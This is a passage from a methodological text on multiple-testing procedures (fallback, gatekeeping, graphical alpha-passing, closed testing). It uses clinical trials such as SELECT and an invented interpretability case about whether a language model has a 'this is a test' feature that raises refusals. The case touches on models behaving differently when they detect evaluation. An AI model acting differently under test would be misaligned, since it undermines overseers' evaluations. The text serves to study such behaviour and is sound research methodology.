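Wiens and Dmitrienko consider the fallback procedure a viable alternative to the fixed sequence when the first test may lack power. For a chain, the team must also ask whether the later claims make sense without the first.

Suppose the later hypotheses don't mention the label and concern only how pushing along the direction affects refusals and the answer to "Is this a test?". With p-values of 0.08, 0.001 and 0.004, a team using the fallback procedure could report two effects of an unlabeled direction, which would be a coherent and possibly useful result.

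If the causal claim is instead "the model's representation of being tested makes it cautious", the same result is incoherent, because that claim presupposes the link that failed. The mistake is using 0.001 as the p-value for this labeled claim. The claim is true only if the existence and causal links both hold, so by the intersection–union rule its p-value is the larger of the two links' p-values, 0.08. The labeled report claim also has a p-value of 0.08. With 0.08 for all three claims, the team cannot reject any of the null hypotheses under any of the four procedures.

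A team can therefore use the fallback procedure for a chain if its plan states the later hypotheses without the label. If the team wants only the labeled claims, the fixed sequence is better, because fallback wastes alpha by reserving it for links that the team could not claim after a failure.

### What a broken sequence cost in SELECT

SELECT, a trial of semaglutide, shows what a team can lose when a testing sequence stops early. Lincoff and colleagues gave weekly semaglutide or a placebo to 17,604 people with cardiovascular disease who were overweight or obese but did not have diabetes (*Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Obesity without Diabetes*, 2023). The primary endpoint combined death from cardiovascular causes, nonfatal heart attack and nonfatal stroke. If semaglutide reduced it, the investigators would test three secondary endpoints in a fixed order.

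The table lists the results in that order. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, and a value below 1 favors semaglutide.

| Endpoint | Semaglutide | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary composite | 6.5% | 8.0% | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.90) | < 0.001 |
| Death from cardiovascular causes | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.85 (0.71 to 1.01) | 0.07 |
| Heart failure composite | 3.4% | 4.1% | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Not tested |
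| Death from any cause | 4.3% | 5.2% | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.93) | Not tested |

Cardiovascular death needed a p-value below 0.023, a threshold that allowed for a planned interim analysis. Its p-value was 0.07, which would also have missed 0.05. Formal testing stopped there, so the investigators did not formally test death from any cause. The confidence interval for that endpoint implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would probably have passed if the plan had put the endpoint first or had divided alpha equally among the three secondary endpoints. Death from any cause was also the easier endpoint to establish, with 833 deaths in total, 485 of them from cardiovascular causes.

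This loss came from the chosen order. A drug can reduce deaths overall without reducing cardiovascular deaths, so the mortality claim did not depend on the cardiovascular one, and the fallback procedure would have suited it. Unlike the carvedilol investigators, the SELECT team had planned to test mortality, which makes the result more credible than a difference found by searching the data. But the trial's 5% guarantee does not cover that result.

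Lincoff and colleagues followed their plan. They gave no p-values for the two untested endpoints and warned against inferring definite effects from the intervals. *CVOT Summit Report 2023* also left those p-values blank. Scirica, Lincoff and colleagues (2024) were less consistent in their follow-up paper on mortality, *The Effect of Semaglutide on Mortality and COVID-19–Related Deaths*. They call their comparisons "hypothesis generating" in the methods and limitations, but in the discussion they write that semaglutide reduced deaths from any cause by 19%, and they present SELECT as the first randomized study to demonstrate such a benefit for a treatment that causes meaningful weight loss. The abstract, which is the part most people read, does not mention the failed test.

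Later papers can omit the qualification entirely. Wilkinson, Goldney and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiorenal outcomes of weight loss interventions in people with CKD*, write that randomized trials have confirmed semaglutide's benefits for "cardiovascular morbidity and mortality" in people with and without type 2 diabetes. SELECT, which enrolled only people without diabetes, did not formally confirm a reduction in cardiovascular deaths or in deaths from any cause.

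The 2026 label for Wegovy (semaglutide), published by the FDA, uses more careful wording, listing death from any cause as "Not statistically significant based on the prespecified testing hierarchy". Readers could still think that the investigators tested the endpoint and got a poor result. "Not tested because an earlier endpoint failed" would be clearer, and a team reporting a broken chain should use similar words.

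### What a failed gate means

A failed gate leaves a link unproved but does not show that it is false. In SELECT, the confidence interval for cardiovascular death runs from a 29% reduction to a 1% increase, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit or with none.

A gate can also fail because of something that happened during the study. Scirica and colleagues found that cardiovascular death rates were lower with semaglutide before and after the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, but similar in the two groups during it. Fewer people on semaglutide died of infections, and they suggest that this left more of them alive and at risk of cardiovascular death. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it does not permit formal tests of the later hypotheses in the chain.

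*GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 agonists in obese patients with HFpEF*, a meta-analysis of a related group of patients, shows how to read such a result correctly. It combined a SELECT subgroup with a trial of another drug, tirzepatide, and found a hazard ratio for death of 0.90, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.22. The researchers called this inconclusive, noting that only 170 of the 3,004 patients had died.

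In the running case, *D* is the increase in the refusal rate when the team raises the feature, compared with a random push, and the causal null is *D* ≤ 5 percentage points. The table shows four invented results with 90% intervals. Each end of an interval corresponds to a one-sided test at 0.05.

| Estimate of *D* | 90% interval | Causal gate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 8 to 16 | Passes | The feature raises refusals by more than 5 points |
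| 8 points | 3 to 13 | Fails | Unproved: there is an increase, but it may be below 5 points |
| 4 points | −3 to 11 | Fails | Unproved: there may be no effect or a large one |
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | Fails | Any increase is smaller than 5 points |

Only the result in the last row is evidence that the effect is absent, in the sense of being too small to matter. To claim this formally, the team needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter. The test needs a margin because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. With a margin of 5, the team tests the null hypotheses *D* ≥ 5 and *D* ≤ −5, each at 0.05, and claims equivalence only if it rejects both. It rejects both here because the interval from −2 to 4 lies entirely between −5 and 5. The team does not have to divide alpha between the two tests, because it must reject both hypotheses to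 claim equivalence.

The team must set the margin before seeing the data, because with a wide enough margin it could declare almost any effect negligible. It also needs enough data for a narrow interval, often more than the original gate required. If the team wants to report the absence of an effect as a confirmed finding in the same study, its plan must reserve alpha for that claim, for example by testing the chain at 0.04 and the equivalence of the causal effect at 0.01. The equivalence interval would then have to be wider than the ones in the table.

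A precise estimate near zero can also come from an experiment that could not have detected an effect. The push may have been too weak, or the code may have applied it at the wrong layer. The team can check by running the same procedure with a direction already known to change refusals in that model. If that direction has its usual effect and the "this is a test" feature still has almost none, the team has good evidence that the feature makes little difference to refusals at the tested strength and on the tested kind of prompt. The model could still have another direction that represents being tested and does affect refusals.

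## Testing many candidate features at once

Teams usually have several candidate features, because a probe gives a different direction at every layer and a sparse autoencoder may contain many features that are active on test prompts. Suppose a team has four candidates for "this is a test" and, for each one, tests existence, cause and report in a fixed sequence at the 0.05 level. Each chain has an error rate of at most 5%. But if none of the four features represents testing and the existence tests are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the four chains have to share a single alpha of 0.05.

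The table gives invented p-values for all twelve tests because comparing the procedures requires a full set. A team that stops at failed gates would never run some of these tests.

| Feature | Existence | Cause | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The simplest valid plan gives each of the four features a quarter of alpha, 0.0125, and runs a separate fixed sequence of tests for each. Feature A passes all three of its tests, while the other features fail their first, B narrowly. The team no longer needs the 0.0125 it set aside for A, and gatekeeping procedures for several hypotheses let the team reuse it. These procedures differ mainly in which tests can receive that alpha.

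### Serial and parallel gatekeeping

In clinical trials, statisticians usually group hypotheses into families, such as primary and secondary endpoints, and place a gate between one family and the next. In serial gatekeeping, the team can test the second family only if it rejects every null hypothesis in the first, while parallel gatekeeping requires only one rejection.

The rejection gain factor, written ρ, is the share of alpha that the next family receives. In serial gatekeeping, ρ is 1 if the team rejects every null in the first family and 0 otherwise. In parallel gatekeeping with an equal Bonferroni split, ρ is the fraction of the first family's nulls that the team rejects. The team can safely reuse the alpha from a rejected null for the same reason as in the fallback procedure.

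In *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures*, Bretz, Posch and colleagues (2011) reanalyze a cardiovascular trial from Dmitrienko and Tamhane that compared a new compound with placebo on two primary and two secondary endpoints. The primary p-values were 0.0121 and 0.0337, and the secondary ones were 0.0084 and 0.0160. A Bonferroni split of 0.05 gives each primary endpoint a threshold of 0.025, so the first passes and the second fails. Half of the primary family passed, so ρ is 0.5 and the secondary family receives 0.025. Holm's procedure at that level has thresholds of 0.0125 and 0.025, so both secondary endpoints pass.

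The Holm procedure would have raised the second primary endpoint's threshold to 0.05 after the first success. But if that second test failed, no alpha would be left for the next family, because the test would have used the whole 0.05. Dmitrienko, Tamhane and Wiens (2008), in *General multistage gatekeeping procedures*, call a procedure separable if it avoids this problem. Bonferroni is separable, but Holm, Hochberg and fallback are not. They truncate these three procedures, holding back part of the alpha for the next family.

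The truncated Holm test mixes the Holm and Bonferroni thresholds. With *m* hypotheses in the family, it compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with

[γ/(*m* − *i* + 1) + (1 − γ)/*m*] × α.

The team chooses γ between 0 and 1 in advance. When γ = 0 the test is the Bonferroni test, and when γ = 1 it is the ordinary Holm test. If the team rejects *r* of the *m* nulls, with *r* < *m*, then ρ = (1 − γ) × *r*/*m*. If it rejects all *m*, then ρ = 1.

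With γ = 0.5, the cardiovascular trial's primary thresholds are 0.025 and 0.0375. Both primary endpoints now pass, so the secondary family gets the full 0.05, and both secondary endpoints pass too. This gain depends on the second primary p-value being below 0.0375, as the table shows with two invented values in its place.

| Second primary p-value | Bonferroni, parallel | Truncated Holm (γ = 0.5), parallel | Holm, serial |
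|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0337 (actual) | One primary, both secondary | All four | All four |
| 0.040 | One primary, both secondary | One primary | All four |
| 0.060 | One primary, both secondary | One primary | One primary |

In the last two rows, truncation leaves only 0.0125 for the secondary family. Holm then requires a p-value of 0.00625 or less, so 0.0084 is too large. A higher γ therefore makes it easier to complete the first family but harder to reach the second. The FDA similarly notes that companies may prefer plain Bonferroni to the more powerful Holm for their primary endpoints because Bonferroni leaves more alpha for the secondary ones.

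### Why families of links fit features badly

Serial gatekeeping blocks every causal and report test for the four features if the existence links form one family, the causal links a second and the report links a third. It requires rejecting every null in a family before testing the next, and Holm's procedure at 0.05 rejects the existence nulls for A, B and C but not for D, whose p-value is 0.40. With this grouping, a team would have to be nearly certain of every candidate before it could test what any of them does.

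Parallel gatekeeping has a worse problem, because it can support a causal claim about a feature that failed the existence test. With a Bonferroni split, only A passes the existence test at 0.0125. This rejects one of the four existence nulls, so the causal family receives 0.0125, or about 0.0031 for each feature. A's causal p-value of 0.009 is too large to pass, but C's p-value of 0.0001 passes.

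The team would then have shown that A exists and that C has an effect. The familywise error rate is still at most 5%, as the procedure guarantees. But A's success allowed the team to test C's effect, even though the two features are unrelated and C had failed its own existence test. The claim "C's representation of being tested makes the model cautious" assumes a link between C and being tested that the existence test failed to establish.

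As in the single-chain case, the team could give C's labeled causal claim the larger of its existence and causal p-values, 0.020, which removes the unsupported claim about C. But A's causal test still has a threshold of 0.0031, because the team split A's alpha across four features, three of which had not passed.

Tree-structured gatekeeping deals with both problems by specifying which earlier hypotheses must be rejected before each hypothesis can be tested. The FDA illustrates this with a trial that compares a treatment with a control on two endpoints. The company first tests non-inferiority on endpoint 1. If that succeeds, it can test superiority on endpoint 1 and non-inferiority on endpoint 2, splitting alpha between the two tests. It can test superiority on endpoint 2 only after showing non-inferiority on endpoint 2. Similarly, feature C's causal test depends on C passing its existence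 test, not on A's results.

### Closed testing as the common basis

Like the fallback procedure, all these procedures can be written as closed tests, which reject a null hypothesis only if they also reject every joint hypothesis that contains it. Closed testing controls the familywise error rate because the joint hypothesis combining all the true nulls is itself true. The team can falsely reject one of those nulls only if it also rejects this joint hypothesis. The test of the joint hypothesis has an error rate of at most 5%, so the chance of any false rejection is also at most 5%.

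Gatekeeping procedures differ in how they weight the p-values when testing each joint hypothesis. Bretz and colleagues work through a trial with two doses and two endpoints, where the secondary endpoint for each dose depends on the primary endpoint for the same dose. Two features, each with an existence link and a causal link, have the same structure. The table translates their weights for the eight joint hypotheses that contain "A has no causal effect". The team rejects a joint hypothesis if any p-value in it is at most that p-value's weight times alpha. A dash means the null is not part of the joint hypothesis.

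| Nulls assumed true together | A exists | B exists | A causes | B causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both existence nulls, A's causal null | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| A's existence null, both causal nulls | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| A's existence and causal nulls | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| B's existence null, both causal nulls | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B's existence null, A's causal null | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
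| Both causal nulls | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A's causal null alone | – | – | 1 | – |

A's causal p-value has zero weight in the first four rows, which all include A's existence null. In the fourth row, only A's existence p-value counts, so no steering result for A, however strong, and no result for B can make up for a failed existence test for A.

The drawback is that *m* nulls produce 2*ᵐ* − 1 joint hypotheses, which is 15 for this table's four nulls but 4,095 for the twelve in the running example. Bretz and colleagues explain that a team does not need to go through them all if removing a hypothesis never lowers the weight of any that remain. The team can then reach the same decisions by testing individual hypotheses one after another, in at most *m* rejections.

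### The graphical method

The graphical method produces weights that satisfy this condition. Bretz and colleagues draw each null hypothesis as a node that holds some alpha. When a hypothesis is rejected, its alpha moves along arrows to other nodes, and the weight on each arrow sets the share that moves along it. Before seeing the data, the team fixes the starting amounts of alpha, which must total no more than 0.05, and the arrow weights, which must total no more than 1 across the arrows leaving each node.

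The team then looks for any node whose p-value is at most the alpha it holds. If it rejects null *r*, every remaining null *j* receives its share:

new αⱼ = αⱼ + αᵣ*g*ᵣⱼ,

where *g*ᵣⱼ is the weight of the arrow from *r* to *j*. The team deletes node *r* and reconnects the arrows that passed through it:

new *g*ᵢⱼ = (*g*ᵢⱼ + *g*ᵢᵣ*g*ᵣⱼ) / (1 − *g*ᵢᵣ*g*ᵣᵢ).

The numerator sums the weights of the direct route from *i* to *j* and the route through the deleted node, *r*. The denominator corrects for alpha that would have gone from *i* to *r* and straight back. If all of *i*'s alpha would have gone to *r* and back, the new weight is 0. The process continues until no remaining p-value is small enough to reject its hypothesis. When the team could reject several hypotheses at once, the order in which it rejects them does not affect the final result.

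*graphMTP* (Le, Yi and He, 2026) gives a small example with two primary hypotheses that start at a level of 0.0125 each, a secondary hypothesis that starts at 0, and a weight of 0.5 on every arrow. Rejecting the first primary hypothesis adds 0.00625 to the level of each of the other two. The weight on each remaining arrow then becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If the second primary hypothesis is also rejected, at its new level of 0.01875, that whole level passes to the secondary hypothesis, which is tested at 0.025, the full alpha in the example.

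The graph controls the error rate under any correlation between tests. Until the first false rejection, every true null is still in the graph. Rejections can only raise the alpha of the remaining nodes, so each true null has at most the alpha it would have if the team had rejected every false null. Those amounts add up to at most 0.05, so the chance that any true null has a p-value below its level is at most 0.05.

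Several earlier procedures are simple graphs. A fixed sequence is a line of nodes with all the alpha on the first, and Holm's procedure for two hypotheses is a pair of nodes with an alpha of 0.025 each and an arrow in each direction.

### The four features worked through

For features A to D, the team assigns an alpha of 0.0125 to each existence null and zero to the other eight nulls. An arrow of weight 1 runs from each feature's existence null to its causal null, and another runs from its causal null to its report null. Arrows of weight 1/3 run from each report null to the existence nulls of the other three features. Alpha therefore stays within a feature until all three of its nulls have been rejected.

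1. A's existence p-value is 0.002, below 0.0125, so the team rejects the null and the 0.0125 moves to A's causal test.
2. A's causal p-value of 0.009 and report p-value of 0.011 are also below 0.0125. A's chain is complete.
3. A's 0.0125 is split three ways. B, C and D each receive about 0.0042, which raises their existence thresholds to 0.0167.
4. B's existence p-value is 0.015. It would have failed at 0.0125 but passes at 0.0167. Its causal p-value of 0.010 passes too.
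5. B's report p-value is 0.030, above 0.0167, so its chain stops there.
6. C's existence p-value is 0.020, above 0.0167. The team never tests its causal link, despite the p-value of 0.0001.
7. D's existence p-value of 0.40 fails, and the procedure ends.

The team can claim that A represents "this is a test", makes the model more cautious, and affects what the model reports. It can claim only the first two for B, and nothing for C or D. The next table compares this result with the alternatives.

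| Procedure | Links established |
|---|---|
| Separate fixed sequences at 0.0125 | A: all three |
| Holm on all twelve tests | A: existence; C: cause |
| Serial gatekeeping, Holm within families | A, B and C: existence |
| Parallel gatekeeping, Bonferroni within families | A: existence; C: cause |
| Graph with one chain per feature | A: all three; B: existence and cause |

Unlike the graph, serial gatekeeping establishes that C exists, because it uses the full 0.05 on existence tests before testing anything else. A team that mainly wants a reliable list of features would do better with serial gatekeeping, or could simply use Holm on the existence tests.

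The graph also makes the result for one feature depend on another. If B's report p-value had been 0.015 instead of 0.030, B's chain would have been complete and its alpha would have gone in equal parts to C and D. Their thresholds would have risen to 0.025, and C would have passed its existence test and then its causal test. So whether the team can claim anything about C depends on whether the model can report B. Holm's procedure has the same property, as does any method that reuses alpha. B's success reduces the evidence the team demands for C, but C must still pass its own existence test, whereas parallel gatekeeping would let B's success replace that test.

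The graph applies Holm's procedure to whole chains instead of single hypotheses. With four features, each chain starts at a significance level of 0.05/4. When one chain is complete, the other three are tested at 0.05/3 each, and when two are complete, the remaining two are tested at 0.05/2 each.

The arrows within a feature matter just as much. The example puts the report link after the causal link. If the report claim presupposes only existence, the two links branch side by side and each gets 0.00625 of A's 0.0125. A's p-values of 0.009 and 0.011 are then both too large. A's chain never finishes, so B's threshold stays at 0.0125, and the team can claim only that A exists, instead of making five claims. The team should still draw the branches if its claims require them, but it should know before collecting the data that branching could leave it with fewer supported claims.

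### How many candidates a graph can handle

The logic of the graph works for any number of features, but its power falls as the list grows. The table shows how sharing alpha equally among features affects the first link of each chain. It assumes a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic and 80% power at an alpha of 0.05.

| Number of features | Starting alpha for each | Power of that test |
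|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 21% |
| 5,000 | 0.00001 | 4% |

Reusing alpha helps little when the list of features is long. If one of four features passes every test in its chain, the thresholds for the other three rise by a third. With 100 features, the same success raises the other thresholds only from 0.0005 to about 0.000505. A graph over a whole sparse autoencoder dictionary would therefore miss almost every feature of ordinary strength. A screen that controls the false discovery rate is a better first step for lists that long, and the team can then use the graph to test the few features that pass on new data.

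With a short list, the team can gain some power by replacing the Bonferroni test inside the closed procedure. One of the two options Bretz and colleagues describe is to calculate exact thresholds, which the team can do if it knows how the test statistics are correlated. In their two-dose example, with an overall alpha of 0.025, a correlation of 0.5 between the dose comparisons raises the starting thresholds from 0.0125 to only about 0.0135.

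The other option is the Simes test, which takes into account whether several p-values are small together. In an example from Bretz and colleagues, the primary endpoints have p-values of 0.01 and 0.005 and the secondary ones have 0.015 and 0.022. The Simes test rejects all four null hypotheses, whereas the Bonferroni graph rejects only the two primary ones. However, the Simes test requires the test statistics to be positively related in a particular way, which Bretz and colleagues warn is hard to verify. Features could easily violate this requirement. For instance, if one direction stands for "test" and another for "ordinary use", the same sampling accident could strengthen one result and weaken the other. A Simes plan also generally loses the step-by-step shortcut, so the team may have to work through the joint hypotheses. For most feature studies, the Bonferroni graph is the safer choice.

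For long lists, closed testing can also support statements about sets of features that a team chooses after seeing the data. The team must still fix the graph, including the features on it, beforehand.

### Drawing families instead of single hypotheses

Even with four features, the graph has twelve nodes and twenty arrows. *A Graphical Framework for Testing Hierarchically Structured Hypothesis Families* (Qiu, Yu and Guo, 2026) simplifies such plans by drawing one node for each family of hypotheses. The families are arranged in ordered layers, and alpha can move only from an earlier layer to a later one. The team tests each family once with a method chosen in advance, calculates how much alpha that method leaves unused, and passes that amount along the arrows.

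They demonstrate this on a diabetes trial with three doses and three endpoints, using these p-values:

| Endpoint | High dose | Medium dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin A1c (primary) | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Fasting glucose | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| HDL cholesterol | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.051 |

Both of their plans start with a significance level of 0.04 for the primary family and 0.005 for each of the others. The first plan treats the two secondary endpoints as equally important and tests the doses within each family in a fixed sequence from high to low. All three primary tests pass, so each secondary family receives half of the 0.04, which raises its level to 0.025. For glucose, the high dose passes but the medium dose fails with a p-value of 0.026, so the low dose isn't tested, even though its p-value is 0.013. For cholesterol, the high and medium doses pass, which brings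 the total to six rejections.

The second plan ranks glucose above cholesterol and uses a truncated Hochberg test with γ = 0.6 for the first two families. After the primary family passes, four-fifths of its 0.04 goes to glucose, raising the glucose family's alpha to 0.037. Glucose is significant at all three doses, and its alpha brings the cholesterol family up to 0.05. Cholesterol is significant at the high and medium doses and narrowly misses at the low dose. This plan rejects eight hypotheses in total and reaches different conclusions from the first plan, although both are reasonable and use the same data.

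Neither plan ties a dose's result on glucose to the same dose's result on hemoglobin. A team that grouped features by link in this way would recreate the problem of parallel gatekeeping, because feature A's success on one link could allow feature C to be tested on the next. The team should group by feature, so that A's existence, causal and report links form one family and are tested in a fixed order. The diagram then has four nodes, and a family releases its alpha only if all three links pass.

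Because alpha cannot move backward, the team also has to rank the features. With the order A, B, C, D and equal starting amounts, the results match those of the full graph. With the order D, C, B, A, the first three features fail at 0.0125 before A succeeds, so the team ends with only A's three claims. Ranking is sensible if earlier work suggests that some candidates are stronger. Otherwise the full graph is better, since its results do not depend on which feature the team tests first.

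Qiu and colleagues do not claim that their procedure is more powerful than the ordinary graph. The two gave identical results when they simulated two families of two hypotheses 10,000 times in each of four scenarios. When three of the four nulls were false, both detected an average of 56.3% of the real effects. A superchain procedure, which retests earlier families when more alpha becomes available, detected 58.7%. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams of families also become cumbersome when there are many families, so their method makes a plan easier to read but does not make long lists of hypotheses feasible.

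### Software and its limits

Software can do the updates. The R package gMCP has offered a graphical editor since 2011, and graphicalMCP runs the same kind of procedure from code, which is easier to repeat over many simulated datasets. The newer graphMTP, by Le and colleagues, is an interactive application where users draw the nodes and arrows and see the levels change after each rejection. It can also schedule interim analyses, and it saves the plan and records every submitted test with the threshold that applied at the time.

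The software checks that the starting alphas add up to no more than 1, not 0.05, so the user has to keep the total within the intended limit. Its button for exploring a rejection updates the graph without checking a p-value. The arrows leaving a node must add up to exactly 0 or 1, which is stricter than the theory requires and rules out plans that pass on only part of a node's alpha. For sequential tests, no active hypothesis can have an alpha below 0.00001, so an equal split of 0.05 can cover at most 5,000 features. The saved file has no protection against tampering, so a team that wants to prove it fixed its graph in advance should also deposit the plan somewhere the team cannot later edit it.

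## Testing whether the feature exists

Every later claim in the running case depends on the existence gate. But researchers use "exists" for several different findings, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

### Four meanings of "exists"

| Meaning | Null hypothesis | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable: researchers can read the information from the activations | The feature's AUROC is at most 0.70, or no higher than an untrained network gives | Prompts that cross purpose with format; the same analysis on randomized networks |
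| Found: a sparse autoencoder has a unit for it | The best unit tracks tests no better than the best unit in a random dictionary | The same search in a dictionary of random directions |
| Recurrent: the unit reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder | A matching unit appears in at most half of retrained dictionaries | Randomly rotated dictionaries, which show how often units match by chance |
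| Used: the feature affects what the model does | Changing the feature does not change behavior | An equal push in a random direction |

Decodability suits the first gate in the running case, because the claim there is that the feature carries information about whether a prompt is a test. If the feature is a sparse autoencoder unit and the team wants to make claims about that particular unit, it should also require recurrence. Each test can use the full alpha, because both must pass. Whether the model uses the feature should be tested at the causal gate. If the team required use at the first gate, it could never report a feature that the model carries but does not use. As before, the exception is a label like "believes it is being tested", which does require evidence of use at the first gate.

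### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content, because the analysis covered many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same reasoning to neural networks:

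1. Take a system that cannot contain the mechanism in question. For anything a network learns in training, a network with the same architecture and random weights will do.
2. Run the complete analysis on it.
3. If the analysis still produces a finding, a similar finding in the trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

Networks with random weights often produce findings too. Such a network still gives each word its own vector, so texts with different words produce different activations, and a probe can learn which vectors go with negative reviews. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove these findings, because the activations really do contain information about the label, which comes from the input. A probe that beats guessing therefore shows only that this information is present. Testing whether training added any requires comparing the probe with probes on randomized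 networks.

The paper turns this comparison into a significance test. The team runs its analysis on the trained network and on *B* randomized ones, then computes

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1).

If training added nothing, the trained network would be like one more random draw and equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 networks. A p-value of 0.05 or less would then occur at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 random networks. A team testing four features at 0.0125 each, as in the graph for features A to D, would need at least 79 random networks.

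The paper reports three probing experiments with 100 randomized networks each. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing from every layer of the language model BERT, but no layer differed significantly from the randomized networks. In the second, which tested parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers differed significantly from the randomized networks. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, and the randomized networks kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers did better than the random ones, with a Z-score of about 25.

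The sentiment result is a failed gate, so BERT may still represent sentiment, especially since the probes used only an average over each sentence. The experiments show how much the choice of null matters. The test measures what the later layers add when the embeddings are held fixed, and what training adds when everything is randomized. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null, but a rotation leaves a linear probe's accuracy unchanged, so this null is useful only for claims about particular units.

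In the running case, the team should require the feature to exceed 0.70 in both formats and to beat the randomized networks. It must repeat the whole search in each randomized network, including any choice of layer, because the direction it found in the trained model has no meaning in another network. If the feature scores 0.82 and two of 100 randomized networks score at least that, the p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03, and the feature passes. This control guards against giveaway words that the team did not think to balance across its prompts. The control cannot confirm the label, because the trained network may also have learned to recognize multiple-choice templates better than a random one.

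### Whether a feature recurs when the dictionary is retrained

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

Later studies found more overlap in smaller models. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these rarely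 recurring features, which leveled off at about 8%.

Sparsity settings can matter more than the model in determining whether features recur across dictionaries. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries on Pythia-70m at each of three sparsity settings. When the autoencoder could use 64 features per token, 64% of the features recurred in all three dictionaries. With 128 features per token, the share was 56%. With 256, it was 3%, partly because most features in those dictionaries were hardly ever active.

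Lim and colleagues also checked whether features could match by chance. They rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After this rotation, no pair reached 0.7. Real matches were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at the two lower settings. A match at 0.7 is therefore good evidence of a shared feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter criterion that requires agreement in both the feature's direction and the encoder weights that determine its activation. A team should prefer this criterion if its claim depends on when the feature is active.

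For a single feature, the team can treat each retrained dictionary as a coin toss. The null hypothesis is that the feature recurs at most half the time. Three seeds are too few because they give only two retrained dictionaries to compare with the original, and matches in both have a p-value of 0.25. Five matches out of five give 0.031. Nine out of ten give 0.011, but eight out of ten give 0.055, which fails at the 0.05 level.

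A feature that doesn't recur across runs may still correspond to something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable features, taken together, spanned nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so the dictionaries may have been describing that region with different axes. A team that sees this should drop the claim about the unit and test decodability with a probe. Features may also recur partly because of the training data. Both studies fed every dictionary the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes matching easier, so recurrence across datasets needs a separate test.

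### Whether dictionaries beat random baselines

Researchers often cite an automated interpretability score as evidence for a dictionary feature. One language model describes the texts on which the feature is active, and a second uses that description to predict where else it will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for trained and randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores differed clearly in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed with size, and the scores overlapped in the largest. Features in the randomized models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety. A high score therefore shows that a feature has a describable pattern, which could be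 as simple as a single word.

Recurrence distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although interpretability scores could remain high.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Their mildest baseline let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to a random starting point at 0.8 or above. It nearly matched ordinary dictionaries on interpretability (0.88 against 0.90) and came close on the share of variance reconstructed (0.79 against 0.85). But a similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so this baseline is not very random. When they froze the directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58, and scores for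 editing facts through the features fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

On the measure closest to the existence gate, however, completely frozen dictionaries did as well as trained ones at one of the sparsity levels tested. Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best tracked a concept such as sentiment and measured how accurately it classified new text, and both kinds of dictionary scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will line up with almost any concept, so finding a unit that tracks tests is weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated a natural unit of the model, even if the unit is useful as a probe.

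They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A dictionary could easily miss a feature for a rare situation like testing. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

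### Knockoffs for screening many features

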